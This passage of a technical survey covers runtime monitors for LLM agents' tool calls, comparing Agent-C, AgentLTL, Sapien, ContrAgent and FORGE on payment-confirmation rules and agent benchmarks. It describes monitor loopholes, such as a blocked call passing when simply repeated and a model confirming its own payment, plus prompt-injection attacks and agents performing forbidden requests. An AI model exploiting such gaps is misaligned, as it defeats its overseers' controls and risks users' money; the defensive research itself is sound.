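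Rules 1 to 3 need only one register and look only forward, so satisfiability is decidable for them together with the workflow rules. Without rule 4, the payment rule, the agent can make payments that nobody confirmed. Such a payment looks like a subtraction but leaves the number of unpaid invoices unchanged, so the counters can be too high. It is decidable whether a machine with this kind of error can reach a given step. Adding rule 4 removes the errors and makes the problem undecidable.

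The payment rule alone does not make satisfiability undecidable. Reading a finite trace backward turns past operators into future ones, so satisfiability is also decidable for one-register rules that only look back. Many rules for blocking calls have this form. Decidability is no longer guaranteed when the rule set also includes obligations such as rule 3, which look forward from an earlier event.

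Another logic for data words replaces temporal operators with variables for positions. Satisfiability is undecidable with three such variables and decidable with two, though deciding it again takes an enormous amount of computation. *Set Automata and Limits of Decidability of Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* (Guha and Rishal, 2026) extends two-variable formulas with tests on what happens between two events with the same value. We need such a test to say that the books don't close between a confirmation and its payment. By the paper's main theorem, the accounting rules are decidable with one currency and undecidable with two independent ones. They become decidable again if closing the dollar books always closes the euro books too, because the two tests are then nested.

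A payment has a recipient and an amount, so each event needs more than one value. With several values, satisfiability is undecidable even with one register and only future operators. Schmitz describes a decidable exception in which the values have a fixed order and a formula may compare a later value only together with all earlier ones. If the recipient comes first, a formula may compare recipient and amount together, but not amounts alone. The worst-case running time is then so high that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that a decision procedure always finishes.

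### Recognizing a doomed trace

Suppose the company with rules A and B also requires the agent to pay every request eventually. No payment can ever go through, so once Ana makes her first request, the session is certain to break a rule. A monitor that checks only the events so far would report nothing until the session ended.

For propositional LTL, deciding whether a trace is doomed is PSPACE-complete. Bauer and colleagues prove that the same problem is undecidable for their first-order logic. For any formula $F$, a trace with one event is doomed under the rule "next $F$" exactly when $F$ is unsatisfiable. A program that could tell whether any given trace is doomed could therefore decide satisfiability, which is undecidable for this logic. Their monitor is sound but incomplete, so every permanent violation it reports is real, but it can miss some.

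A related question is whether a rule can be monitored at all. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, call a formula "violation monitorable" if some monitor reports every violation and never raises a false alarm. The rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" fails this test, as does the rule about refund messages, but the request rule passes if the grant must follow within five time units.

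They also give a test for metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time windows. A formula is violation monitorable if every "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations. "Always $A$" passes because it stands for "not (true until not $A$)". In the rule about requests, "eventually grant" is an "until" inside two negations, so it needs a time limit to pass. The test assumes a finite set of actions without data. With first-order rules, no program can recognize in every case that a violation has become permanent.

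### What an author can do in practice

No tool can answer every question about conflicts, because the problem is undecidable, but a limited search can still find many mistakes. The author can set a maximum trace length and a small number of values, then try all the traces. For A and B, take two people, one payment number and three events. There are five possible events (two requests, two approvals and a payment), so there are $5^3 = 125$ traces. No trace that contains a payment obeys both rules. Without B, the search finds "Ana requests, Ana approves, the agent pays", so B is involved in the conflict.

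This failed search also rules out longer traces that contain a payment and obey both rules, though such a search normally proves nothing about longer traces. If such a trace existed, we could delete everything except one payment and the approval and request that A requires for it. The remaining three events would still obey A and B, so the search would have found them. To check entailment, we search for a trace that obeys $R$ and breaks $S$. A single such trace shows that $R$ does not entail $S$.

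Another option is to limit only the number of values and leave the trace length open. Grounding then turns the rules into propositional LTL, so satisfiability is decidable. In *On Finite Domains in First-Order Linear Temporal Logic*, Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil find that the problem is NP-complete at best, and that its complexity depends on the logic and on how the problem is encoded. Too small a domain can produce false conflicts. For example, if a payment requires approvals from three different people and the domain has only two, the agent seems unable to pay. The rules' author should therefore repeat the check with more values before changing the rules.

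For rules with arithmetic, the rule author can try BLACK, the SMT-based tool by Geatti and colleagues, though its search may never stop if no trace satisfies all the rules.

A rule author can also give up temporal operators. Policies in Cedar, an authorization language developed at Amazon, allow or deny each request based on its user, action, resource and context. Cedar's designers left out loops and general functions so that an SMT solver can compare policies, for example to check whether a new version permits anything the old one forbade. Software outside Cedar has to supply any history a policy needs, perhaps as a context field that records whether the user has confirmed this payment.

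An analysis of single requests would miss the conflict between A and B, however, because no single request is subject to both. A permits a payment only if its requester and approver are the same person, and B permits an approval only if they are different people. The conflict appears only when the analysis includes the requirement that approval come before payment.

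## Memory and time over long sessions

An agent that pays invoices may run for months, and its monitor has to store enough history to check the next call. This stored data is the monitor's evaluation state. For a propositional rule, the state has a fixed size, even if the rule has time windows. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) presents LoomRV, a monitor for timed rules without data. LoomRV computes the largest possible state from the time limits in the formulas and reserves that much memory once, at the start. For the payment rule, the size of the state has no limit unless the possible pairs of recipient and amount are known in advance.

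### How much the payment rule has to store

By the pigeonhole argument, a monitor for the payment rule needs $N$ bits in the worst case if $N$ pairs are possible. If the user has confirmed exactly $k$ pairs, the monitor only has to tell apart the subsets of size $k$, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \;\ge\; k \log_2 \frac{N}{k} \ \text{ bits.}$$

With 50 suppliers and 100,000 amounts, $N$ is five million, and one bit per pair takes 625 kB. For $k = 1{,}000$ confirmed pairs, the minimum is about 13,700 bits, or 1.7 kB. A plain list of those pairs needs 23 bits per pair, or 2.9 kB, which is less than twice the minimum. So a table with one row per confirmed pair, like MonPoly's, is close to the least memory an exact monitor can use.

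### The upper bound and the price of a variable

In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rows a monitor stores for rules that finite tables can handle. Let $d$ be the number of different values in the trace so far, plus the constants in the rule. If there is a fixed limit on how many successive positions can share a timestamp, the number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in $d$, regardless of the trace's length. If an agent pays the same 50 suppliers the same 200 amounts for years, its monitor therefore eventually stops growing.

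The restriction on timestamps is needed for rules about the future. The counterexample combines two "until" formulas with different time limits, on a trace that contains only one value. While the timestamp stays the same, the monitor can't decide either formula and has to keep tables for every undecided position. It can decide a rule that refers only to the past immediately, so these tables don't accumulate.

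The degree of the polynomial is the largest number of columns in any table. A table for "since" has one column per free variable and one for the age of the row, and "until" needs two extra columns. For "once confirm($x$, $y$)" without a time window, the monitor doesn't need the age, so the table needs at most $d^2$ rows. With 50 suppliers and 200 amounts, $d$ is 250 and $d^2$ is 62,500, but the true maximum is $50 \times 200 = 10{,}000$ rows because suppliers never appear in the amount column.

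For a fixed rule, memory grows polynomially with the length of the trace. Adding a temporal operator to the rule adds a table, while adding a variable can multiply the size of an existing table. If eight managers can approve each of the 10,000 pairs, the table for "once approve($m$, $x$, $y$)" can reach 80,000 rows. Adding a variable for currency, with three possible values, raises the limit to 240,000.

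These limits are far off in practice if each row comes from its own event, because 80,000 approvals take a long time to collect. Joins inside a temporal operator can fill a table much faster. Suppose the agent may not pay a flagged amount to a supplier whose approval the user has revoked. Two equivalent violation forms are

`pay(x,y) AND (ONCE revoke(x)) AND (ONCE flag(y))`

`pay(x,y) AND ONCE ((ONCE revoke(x)) AND (ONCE flag(y)))`

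After 50 revocations and 100 flags, the first formula stores 150 rows. The second stores 5,000 more, one for each combination of supplier and amount, because its outer `ONCE` needs its own table.

Logics with variables for moments in time can require much more computing resources. For one such logic, Basin and colleagues cite a method by David Toman. Its bound is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the rule nests its quantifiers.

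### When a monitor can forget

A time window lets the monitor delete rows that are too old. If the window starts at 0, the monitor needs to keep only the latest confirmation of each pair, since earlier ones expire first. For a condition such as "at least an hour ago", it needs to keep only the oldest confirmation, and it can stop counting that confirmation's age at one hour.

An event can also remove rows, but only if the rule mentions that event. Suppose the company drops ACME as a supplier. With "once confirm($x$, $y$)", the monitor must keep ACME's rows, because the rule still allows those payments. With "(not drop($x$)) since confirm($x$, $y$)", the event drop(ACME) deletes them all. In the single-use rule, the payment removes rows in the same way.

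Some rules need less memory if certain values cannot recur. To check that no confirmation number appears twice, a monitor has to store every earlier number. If the software always counts upward, the rule can instead require each number to be larger than the last, so the monitor stores only the most recent number. This version is stricter because it also rejects an unused number that arrives out of order.

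To see how much these choices matter, suppose the user confirms 1,000 different payments a day, spread evenly over the day. The agent makes 990 of them an hour after the confirmation and never makes the other ten. The stored table then has about this many rows:

| Rule | After 1 day | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once", no window | 1,000 | 30,000 | 365,000 |
| "once", 24-hour window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
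| single use, no window | 51 | 341 | 3,691 |

With single-use confirmations, about 41 are awaiting payment at any time ($990 / 24$). The table still grows by ten rows a day because the ten abandoned confirmations stay in it.

The earlier rule for single-use confirmations that expire has two temporal operators, so it has two tables. With a 24-hour window on "once", the "once" table has 1,000 rows after 30 days and the "since" table has 341. Putting the same window on "since" cuts its table to 51 rows without changing any verdict, because a confirmation less than 24 hours old at the payment was also less than 24 hours old at the previous event.

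Even at 200 bytes per row, 30,000 rows take only 6 MB. For a single agent, the window's length should therefore depend on how long a confirmation remains trustworthy, not on memory.

### Slicing and garbage collection

Parametric trace slicing also multiplies bindings, because its table is closed under combination of compatible bindings. Suppose there are three parameters with 100 values each, and each event carries one value. Each parameter in a binding has one of its 100 values or none, so the table can reach $101^3$, or about a million, bindings. Many of these are useless. In an example by Reger, a program creates iterators B and C from collection A and also uses an iterator D. The monitor's bindings include A with D, although the trace never shows that D came from A. *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011) describes the number of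 monitor instances as unbounded in theory and enormous in practice.

Monitors for Java programs can delete many of these instances because their parameters are objects in memory. Once nothing in the program refers to an iterator, no later event can involve it, and Java's garbage collector frees it. The monitor can then delete the automata that were waiting for events on that iterator. Reger proposes analyzing the code in advance to find when objects become unreachable. If a method creates an object and never returns it, passes it on or stores it elsewhere, the object is unreachable when the method ends, and an extra event can signal this to the monitor.

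An agent's arguments are mostly strings, and a string can always reappear. The software may free its copy of "DE123456" after a payment, but the user can type the account number again next month, or the model can copy it from an old e-mail. The rule treats it as the same value, so it is not safe to discard an automaton just because its string is no longer in memory.

The monitor can discard the automaton only if a new one would behave the same way, as with the instances of a parameterized stream. Under the single-use payment rule, this is true after each allowed payment.

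### How DejaVu reuses its codes

DejaVu applies this idea to the binary codes it gives to values. Havelund and Peled, in *BDDs on the Run*, call two values analogous if they relate to all other values in the same way in the monitor's stored state. DejaVu can forget a value when it is analogous to the all-ones code for unseen values. For a stored formula $\psi(x, y)$, the condition on a code $e$ for $x$ is

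$$\text{for every } y:\ \psi(e, y) \leftrightarrow \psi(11\ldots1,\ y)$$

and it must hold for every stored formula that contains $x$. DejaVu finds all such codes together with operations on its decision diagrams.

Their example is the rule that a program may write to a file only if it has opened the file and not closed it since. Two bits give three codes for files and one for everything unseen. The program opens f1, f2 and f3, which uses up the file codes, and then closes all three. When it reopens f1, DejaVu reuses that file's old code. When it opens f4, no code is free, so DejaVu looks for codes to reclaim. f1 must keep its code because it is open, but f2 and f3 are closed, which for this rule is the same as never having been opened, so f4 can take one of their codes. If f2 returns later, it gets a new code and the verdicts are still correct.

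The number of codes therefore limits how many files can be open at once, rather than how many the program can open in total. Reclaiming codes takes a lot of computation because the condition quantifies over all the bits of the other variables, so Havelund and Peled recommend doing it periodically or when codes run short. It also can't free the code for a value that the rule must always distinguish from unseen values. Under the plain payment rule, this is true of every confirmed recipient, so its code stays in use.

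### Reading the whole trace again at every call

A monitor could avoid keeping any state except the log by checking the whole trace again at each call. After $n$ calls, with one event per call, it has read

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

events, whereas an incremental monitor has read $n$. The difference is much larger if the checker also grounds the rule, as Elkoussy and Perez's program does. If every event brings a new recipient and a new amount, there are $i^2$ pairs after event $i$. A checker that reads all $i$ events for each pair then does $i^3$ steps at that call:

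| Calls | Incremental | Whole trace | Whole trace, once per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 26 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 250 billion |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 450 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |

At a microsecond per step, rereading the whole trace at each call takes half a second in total over 1,000 calls, while grounding takes almost three days. At call 30,000, one pass over the trace still takes only 0.03 seconds. Rereading the trace is therefore reasonable for many agents, as long as the checker looks up the current pair instead of trying every pair.

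An incremental monitor has to recover its state after a crash. If it restarts with empty tables, the payment rule blocks payments that the user has confirmed, which is annoying but safe. A block list or a spending cap, however, would let forbidden payments through. The monitor should therefore restore saved tables or replay the log before it allows any calls.

A replay can skip events that no rule mentions. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed the STAC attacks, they gave MonPoly only the 357 positions with a relevant event. Skipping the other positions is safe for "once" without a time limit, since empty positions don't affect it. If a rule has a time window, the remaining events must keep their original timestamps. Skipping positions may also change the meaning of a rule that uses "previous".

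### Measured times

Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, compares two monitors for first-order temporal logic that he helped to develop, DejaVu and the newer Reelay. He used logs of about a million messages each. The average times per message, in microseconds, were:

| Rules | DejaVu | Reelay |
|---|---|---|
| six rules without time limits | 3.8 to 36.6 | 1.0 to 15.1 |
| two timed rules, shortest limits | 13.7 and 7.9 | 5.4 and 5.4 |
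| the same, longer limits | 99.2 and 7.9 | 6.1 and 5.5 |
| the same, longest limits | did not finish | 6.5 and 5.5 |

For rules without time limits, DejaVu and Reelay use the same algorithm, and Ulus suggests that Reelay's lead may come from its programming language and libraries. DejaVu also encodes time in its decision diagrams, which becomes slow as the time limits grow.

In *TimelyMon*, Reese, Silva and Traytel tested their monitor of the same name against MonPoly and VeriMon, which use tables. The largest traces had 500,000 events, and processing took seconds on an Apple laptop processor. On a single worker, MonPoly scaled best with trace length, followed by TimelyMon and then VeriMon. TimelyMon can divide the work among several workers and accepts events out of order, which could help when several agents report to one monitor.

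In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues timed their monitors for rules about an agent's own calls 65,000 times for each set of missions. Calls that needed only a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds. Calls that required a search for a path between computers took longer, but stayed in the microsecond range.

Connecting a monitor to an agent can take longer than the check itself. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) measures this overhead in Python, using dummy monitors that return immediately. The first monitor adds 0.41 milliseconds to an agent invocation, and eight monitors around a tool add 0.87 milliseconds to each tool call. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) reports average peak memory between 22 and 54 MiB for monitors of the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp, on traces of up to 900 sent and received messages. At that length, the program itself probably takes up much of the memory,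 rather than stored messages.

All these delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to produce a tool call, which is usually a second or more. Even Reelay's slowest average, 15 microseconds, is less than a sixty-thousandth of a one-second model call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) confirms this on whole tasks. Its monitor, FORGE, checks each call against rules in Datalog, a logical query language, using a graph of the session's earlier events. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent, including communication. Average task time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds on the τ²-bench airline tasks and stayed about the same on the retail tasks (63.8 and 63.6 seconds).

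Blocked calls add more time than the checks do, because the agent has to call the model again. In FORGE's test on drug-safety questions, agents first had to get an approval they had skipped, and the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

The FORGE measurements provide little evidence about long sessions. In a separate speed test, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions per second, but the test used 998 recorded calls from 128 sessions, about eight per session, and the graph didn't grow. Its developers list incremental evaluation for long sessions as future work and note that it has its own overhead.

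With many agents, a monitor can run out of memory well before it runs out of processor time. Suppose 10,000 agents share a monitor, and each has the 1,000 confirmations a day from the earlier example. Together they produce about 230 confirmations and payments per second. At 15 microseconds each, processing them uses less than half a percent of one core's time. But without a window, the table has 300 million rows after 30 days, or 60 GB at 200 bytes per row.

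If the rule never compares one agent with another, each agent's events can go to a separate monitor. Harvan, Basin and colleagues (2013), in *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, split logs this way to run many copies of MonPoly in parallel. They checked several billion log entries produced by more than 35,000 computers over two years. They also split logs by time. With a 24-hour window on confirmations, a monitor that checks one week of payments needs only that week and the day before it, but without a window it needs the whole log up to the end of that week. A spending cap shared by all agents cannot be checked separately for each agent, because every payment counts toward the same total.

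## How current agent rule languages bind arguments

Agent-C, AgentLTL, ContrAgent and Sapien are recent languages for writing rules about an agent's tool calls. They carry argument values from one event to the next in different ways, so the payment rule looks different in each, and some versions of it do not work. The running trace is a good test because two confirmations, (ACME, 120) and (Bolt, 80), are pending at once. Event 3, which pays ACME 80, should fail, and event 4, which pays ACME 120, should pass. Event 5 repeats event 4 and should fail only if confirmations are single-use.

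### Agent-C: asking a solver about the trace

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduce Agent-C. Its main construct, Before, has four parts: a tool, a condition on its arguments, a second tool, and a condition that can compare the arguments of both calls. The payment rule is

```
before(pay(recipient=x, amount=a), True,
       confirm(recipient=y, amount=b), x == y && a == b)
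```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic with variables for positions in the trace:

$$\text{for every } t:\ \text{pay at } t \rightarrow \text{for some } t' < t:\ \text{confirm at } t' \text{ with the same recipient and amount}$$

The values stay in the trace, so Agent-C needs no table of confirmations. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C writes each event so far, and the proposed one, as an equation. It adds the rules and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of this trace obeys them. At event 3, neither earlier event confirms (ACME, 80), and no later event can change that, so Agent-C rejects the call. It also rejects a call if Z3 does not return an answer within two minutes.

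For a rule that only looks back, a simple lookup would give the same verdict as searching for a continuation. The search matters for After, which requires a later call, for example that the agent closes every file it opens. A missing required call doesn't block other calls, because the agent can still make it later. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks the trace again with an end marker attached. If a required call is still missing, the session ends in an error state, but nothing forces the agent to make that call.

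Each construct relates at most two events, which is too few for single-use confirmations. Compare the traces "confirm, pay, confirm, pay" and "confirm, pay, pay, confirm, pay", where all events have the same recipient and amount. Only the second breaks the single-use rule. But every Agent-C construct has the same truth value on both, as long as it looks only at the calls and their arguments, so no combination of them can tell the traces apart. Numbered confirmations solve this. Agent-C also has Seq, which is true if one call follows another, and its negation can forbid two payments with the same number:

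`not seq(pay(number=c), True, pay(number=d), c == d)`

Conditions can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to functions that read the tools' current data. One of the retail rules lets the agent open an order only if an earlier login returned the ID of the order's owner. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version of this rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so the refund tool has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

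Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls, so a user's confirmation must also be recorded as a tool call. For their tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, that records the user's approval. In a payment system, the software should verify that the user agreed before it logs this call. Otherwise the model could confirm its own payment.

The tests used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), plus 34 new tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent obeys the policy. Utility is the share in which it obeys the policy and also completes the task. On the ordinary tasks, the results were:

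| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every test. Without it, conformance over all 199 tasks was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks. In one case, it tried to send a refund to the customer's PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card.

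Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its rules, so its 100% conformance to those rules mainly confirms that the program works. Utility is more informative, because a monitor that blocked too many calls would keep the agent from completing tasks. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, also titled *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, reports overall utility rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The abstract of the 2025 version gives higher figures, which match the results for ordinary tasks. Some of the gain may come from how utility is defined, since a task completed in violation of the policy counts as a failure.

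The open-weight model Qwen3-32B gained more, with its utility on retail tasks rising from 25.5% to 53.3%. The average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds, including the solver's work and the model's retries after rejections. Agent-C can discard just the rejected tool call and let an open-weight model continue from there, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a commercial model. On the retail tasks, the smaller Qwen3-8B had a utility of 42.1% when Agent-C discarded only the rejected call and 36.5% when it resent the prompt, which also produced two thirds more output.

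### AgentLTL: listing the values in the trace

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, has real quantifiers, which the checker grounds over finite lists of values from the trace. With lists of the payments and the confirmations, an author can write the payment rule as

$$\text{for every } p \text{ in payments, for some } c \text{ in confirmations:}\ \text{same}(p,c) \text{ and } c \text{ before } p$$

The rule writer has to write "same" as a small function that compares both arguments. AgentLTL has a built-in predicate for "before", which compares, for example, the second call of one tool with the third call of another. The running trace has three payments and two confirmations, so the checker tests up to six combinations. The payment at event 3 matches neither confirmation.

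A shorter version is tempting, because AgentLTL also has a predicate CalledWith, which is true if some call to a tool had the given arguments:

$$\text{for every } p \text{ in payments:}\ \text{CalledWith}(\text{confirm},\ \text{recipient and amount of } p)$$

This rule doesn't require the confirmation to come first, so an agent that pays and then asks the user would satisfy it. The rule also can't block event 3. A later confirmation could still make the rule true, so AgentLTL would leave the check until the end of the run. Putting "always" in front changes nothing, because AgentLTL evaluates the built-in predicates over the whole trace at every position.

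Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures with up to 50 tool calls. The tools have neutral names such as tool_a and do simple arithmetic, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A program generates the constraints for each task from a correct solution, with that solution's values filled in. The main test therefore checks constants and call order, but no variables that carry values between calls.

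Each run gets a compliance score, the weighted share of constraints that it satisfies. The constraints can also block calls during the run. In the setting "block and warn", the agent gets a warning instead of a result, but if it immediately repeats exactly the same call, the call goes through. The table shows the average compliance score and the share of correct final answers, each without and with this setting:

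| Model | Compliance, without → with | Correct answers, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 33% → 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 51% → 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 56% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 99% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94% → 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 83% → 77% |

Compliance improved for five of the seven models. The share of correct answers rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but only because two models improved greatly while the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, often reached the right answer in its own way, and blocking made it more compliant but less accurate. A stricter setting, which ends the run after repeated violations, gave the lowest compliance of the three settings for three of the seven models. The exception for repeated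 calls is unacceptable for payments because an agent could make an unconfirmed payment by trying twice.

A separate experiment does use a quantifier to relate data across events. It requires every file path, function name and number in an agent's answer to appear in an earlier tool result. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 public Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that it relied on memory. A stricter prompt made more answers pass, but for the two larger models most of these were refusals such as "I don't know", which pass trivially because they contain nothing for the rule to check.

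The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 simplified tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and similarity to the correct sequence of calls made up a quarter each. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure missing from the training data, correct answers rose from 8% to 46% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. So the model learned more than fixed sequences, but because the reward was mixed, it is impossible to tell how much the compliance score contributed.

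### Sapien: storing calls in variables

A policy in Sapien, the system of Tiffany and colleagues, is a regular expression over tool calls. A dot means "then", a star means "any number of times", and two bars allow the steps of two sequences to interleave. The notation `confirm@c` stores the whole call, including its arguments and result, in the variable `c`. Python conditions on later calls can use `c`.

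If `confirm` is a tool that shows a payment to the user and returns once the user has agreed, a policy for two payments is

```
  (confirm@c . pay(recipient=PREDICATE(rc), amount=PREDICATE(ac)))
||
  (confirm@d . pay(recipient=PREDICATE(rd), amount=PREDICATE(ad)))
```

The functions `rc` and `ac` test whether the proposed recipient and amount equal those in `c`, and `rd` and `ad` do the same for `d`. Sapien turns the expression into an automaton. When a call could belong to either half, Sapien keeps both possibilities, each as a configuration: a state of the automaton together with the values of the variables. On the running trace, this gives:

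| Event | Verdict | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. confirm(ACME, 120) | allowed | $c$ = event 1, or $d$ = event 1 |
| 2. confirm(Bolt, 80) | allowed | $c$ = event 1 and $d$ = event 2, or the reverse |
| 3. pay(ACME, 80) | denied | unchanged |
| 4. pay(ACME, 120) | allowed | ACME's half has finished in both |
| 5. pay(ACME, 120) | denied | unchanged |

Every verdict is correct, and each confirmation automatically works only once because each half contains one payment. Two identical confirmations would also allow two identical payments. MFOTL could express this only by counting.

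But the author has to know the number of payments in advance, and the number of configurations can grow very quickly. With ten such halves and ten pending confirmations, there are $10!$, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign the confirmations to the variables.

For an unknown number of payments, a rule writer can put the confirmation under a star, as in `(confirm@cs)*`, which makes `cs` a list of all confirmations. But the recipient and amount can then match different confirmations again, because a Sapien predicate receives only the one argument it checks. The recipient's predicate can test whether some confirmation in the list was for ACME, and the amount's predicate can test whether some confirmation was for 80. Both tests pass at event 3, so the payment goes through. The writer can avoid this by fixing the recipient in the pattern, as in `pay(recipient="ACME", ...)`, and having the amount's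 predicate search only ACME's confirmations.

This is often possible, because Sapien writes a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model translates the user's request into a policy. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't influence it. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the policy contains a placeholder, and Sapien generates the missing part once the agent has read the list.

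Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models. Without attacks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy. Each model also attempted 20 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. The four models completed 43 tasks in total with Sapien and 45 without it.

For security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task:

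| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The difference is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools the task needs. Most of the attacks Sapien allows depend on the content of a message or file, which a simple comparison can't judge. The tool list doesn't restrict arguments or call order, so the results don't show how much of Sapien's advantage comes from carrying values between calls and how much from constants and call order.

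Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, and generating the policy took 148 seconds. Each check took less than a millisecond, unless a predicate required a language model's judgment. The policy also gave the agent some guidance. On Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed 20% fewer planning steps with it. After a denial on Toolathlon, the agent usually found an acceptable call within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 denials, mostly because the blocked call was the one the task required.

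### ContrAgent: keeping values outside the logic

ContrAgent leaves the logic propositional. Context keys, which are named storage places outside the formula, hold values from earlier events, and counters hold numbers. Suppose each confirmation writes its recipient to the key *payee* and its amount to the key *sum*. ContrAgent has a predicate Match, which tests whether an argument equals the value under a key, so the payment rule becomes

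$$\text{always}\big(\text{Call}(\text{pay}) \rightarrow \text{Match}(\text{recipient}, \text{payee}) \text{ and Match}(\text{amount}, \text{sum})\big)$$

With one confirmation at a time, this is correct. But each key holds a single value, so the second confirmation overwrites the first:

| Event | *payee* | *sum* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. confirm(ACME, 120) | ACME | 120 | |
| 2. confirm(Bolt, 80) | Bolt | 80 | |
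| 3. pay(ACME, 80) | Bolt | 80 | blocked |
| 4. pay(ACME, 120) | Bolt | 80 | blocked, although the user confirmed it |
| 5. pay(ACME, 120) | Bolt | 80 | blocked |

A block list kept the same way would be worse, because adding a second name would unblock the first. More keys help only if the number of pending confirmations is limited. Otherwise a programmer has to keep a table of confirmed pairs in outside code.

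In return, rules are fast to check and possible to analyze. ContrAgent updates each formula after every event, so checking time doesn't depend on the length of the trace. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the median check took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds per tool call, with up to 65 rules loaded.

Before a run, ContrAgent checks whether all the rules can hold together and, if they can't, lists the smallest groups of conflicting rules. One of its example rules requires an approval to occur, so adding a rule that forbids the approval tool would produce a conflict. The check also uses simple arithmetic, such as the fact that a count can't be both at most 5 and more than 7. But it treats each comparison as a separate proposition at each step, so it can't follow a value from one event to the next. It would miss the conflict between a customer service rule that requires the same person to request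 and approve a payment and a finance rule that forbids this. In the propositional version, "same person" can be false at the approval and true at the payment.

ContrAgent also handles duties. A rule can require a certain tool as the next action, and the monitor then rejects anything else. For a duty without a deadline, the monitor reminds the agent at the end of the session and reports a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

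Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, where agents follow written procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. "Success" in the table is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly left undone. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
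| no procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| a second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The tested procedures mostly concern which checks must come first and which limits apply, so the results provide little evidence about relating arguments across calls.

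The AgentDojo test comes closer, with a rule that blocks a call with side effects if its target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool result, the user never mentioned it, and it isn't among the task's legitimate targets. On recorded runs of 22 models, this rule reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and most of the remaining attacks made no harmful tool call. However, the legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a monitor wouldn't have in normal use. A version with rules learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks. Sapien's AgentDojo figures aren't comparable because they assume a fully hijacked agent, while many of the attacks here failed to fool the agent even without the rule.

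### Datalog policies

FORGE, the system of Palumbo and colleagues whose speed came up earlier, uses Datalog. In ordinary Datalog notation, the payment rule is a single line:

`allowed(E) :- pay(E,X,Y), earlier(C,E), confirm(C,X,Y).`

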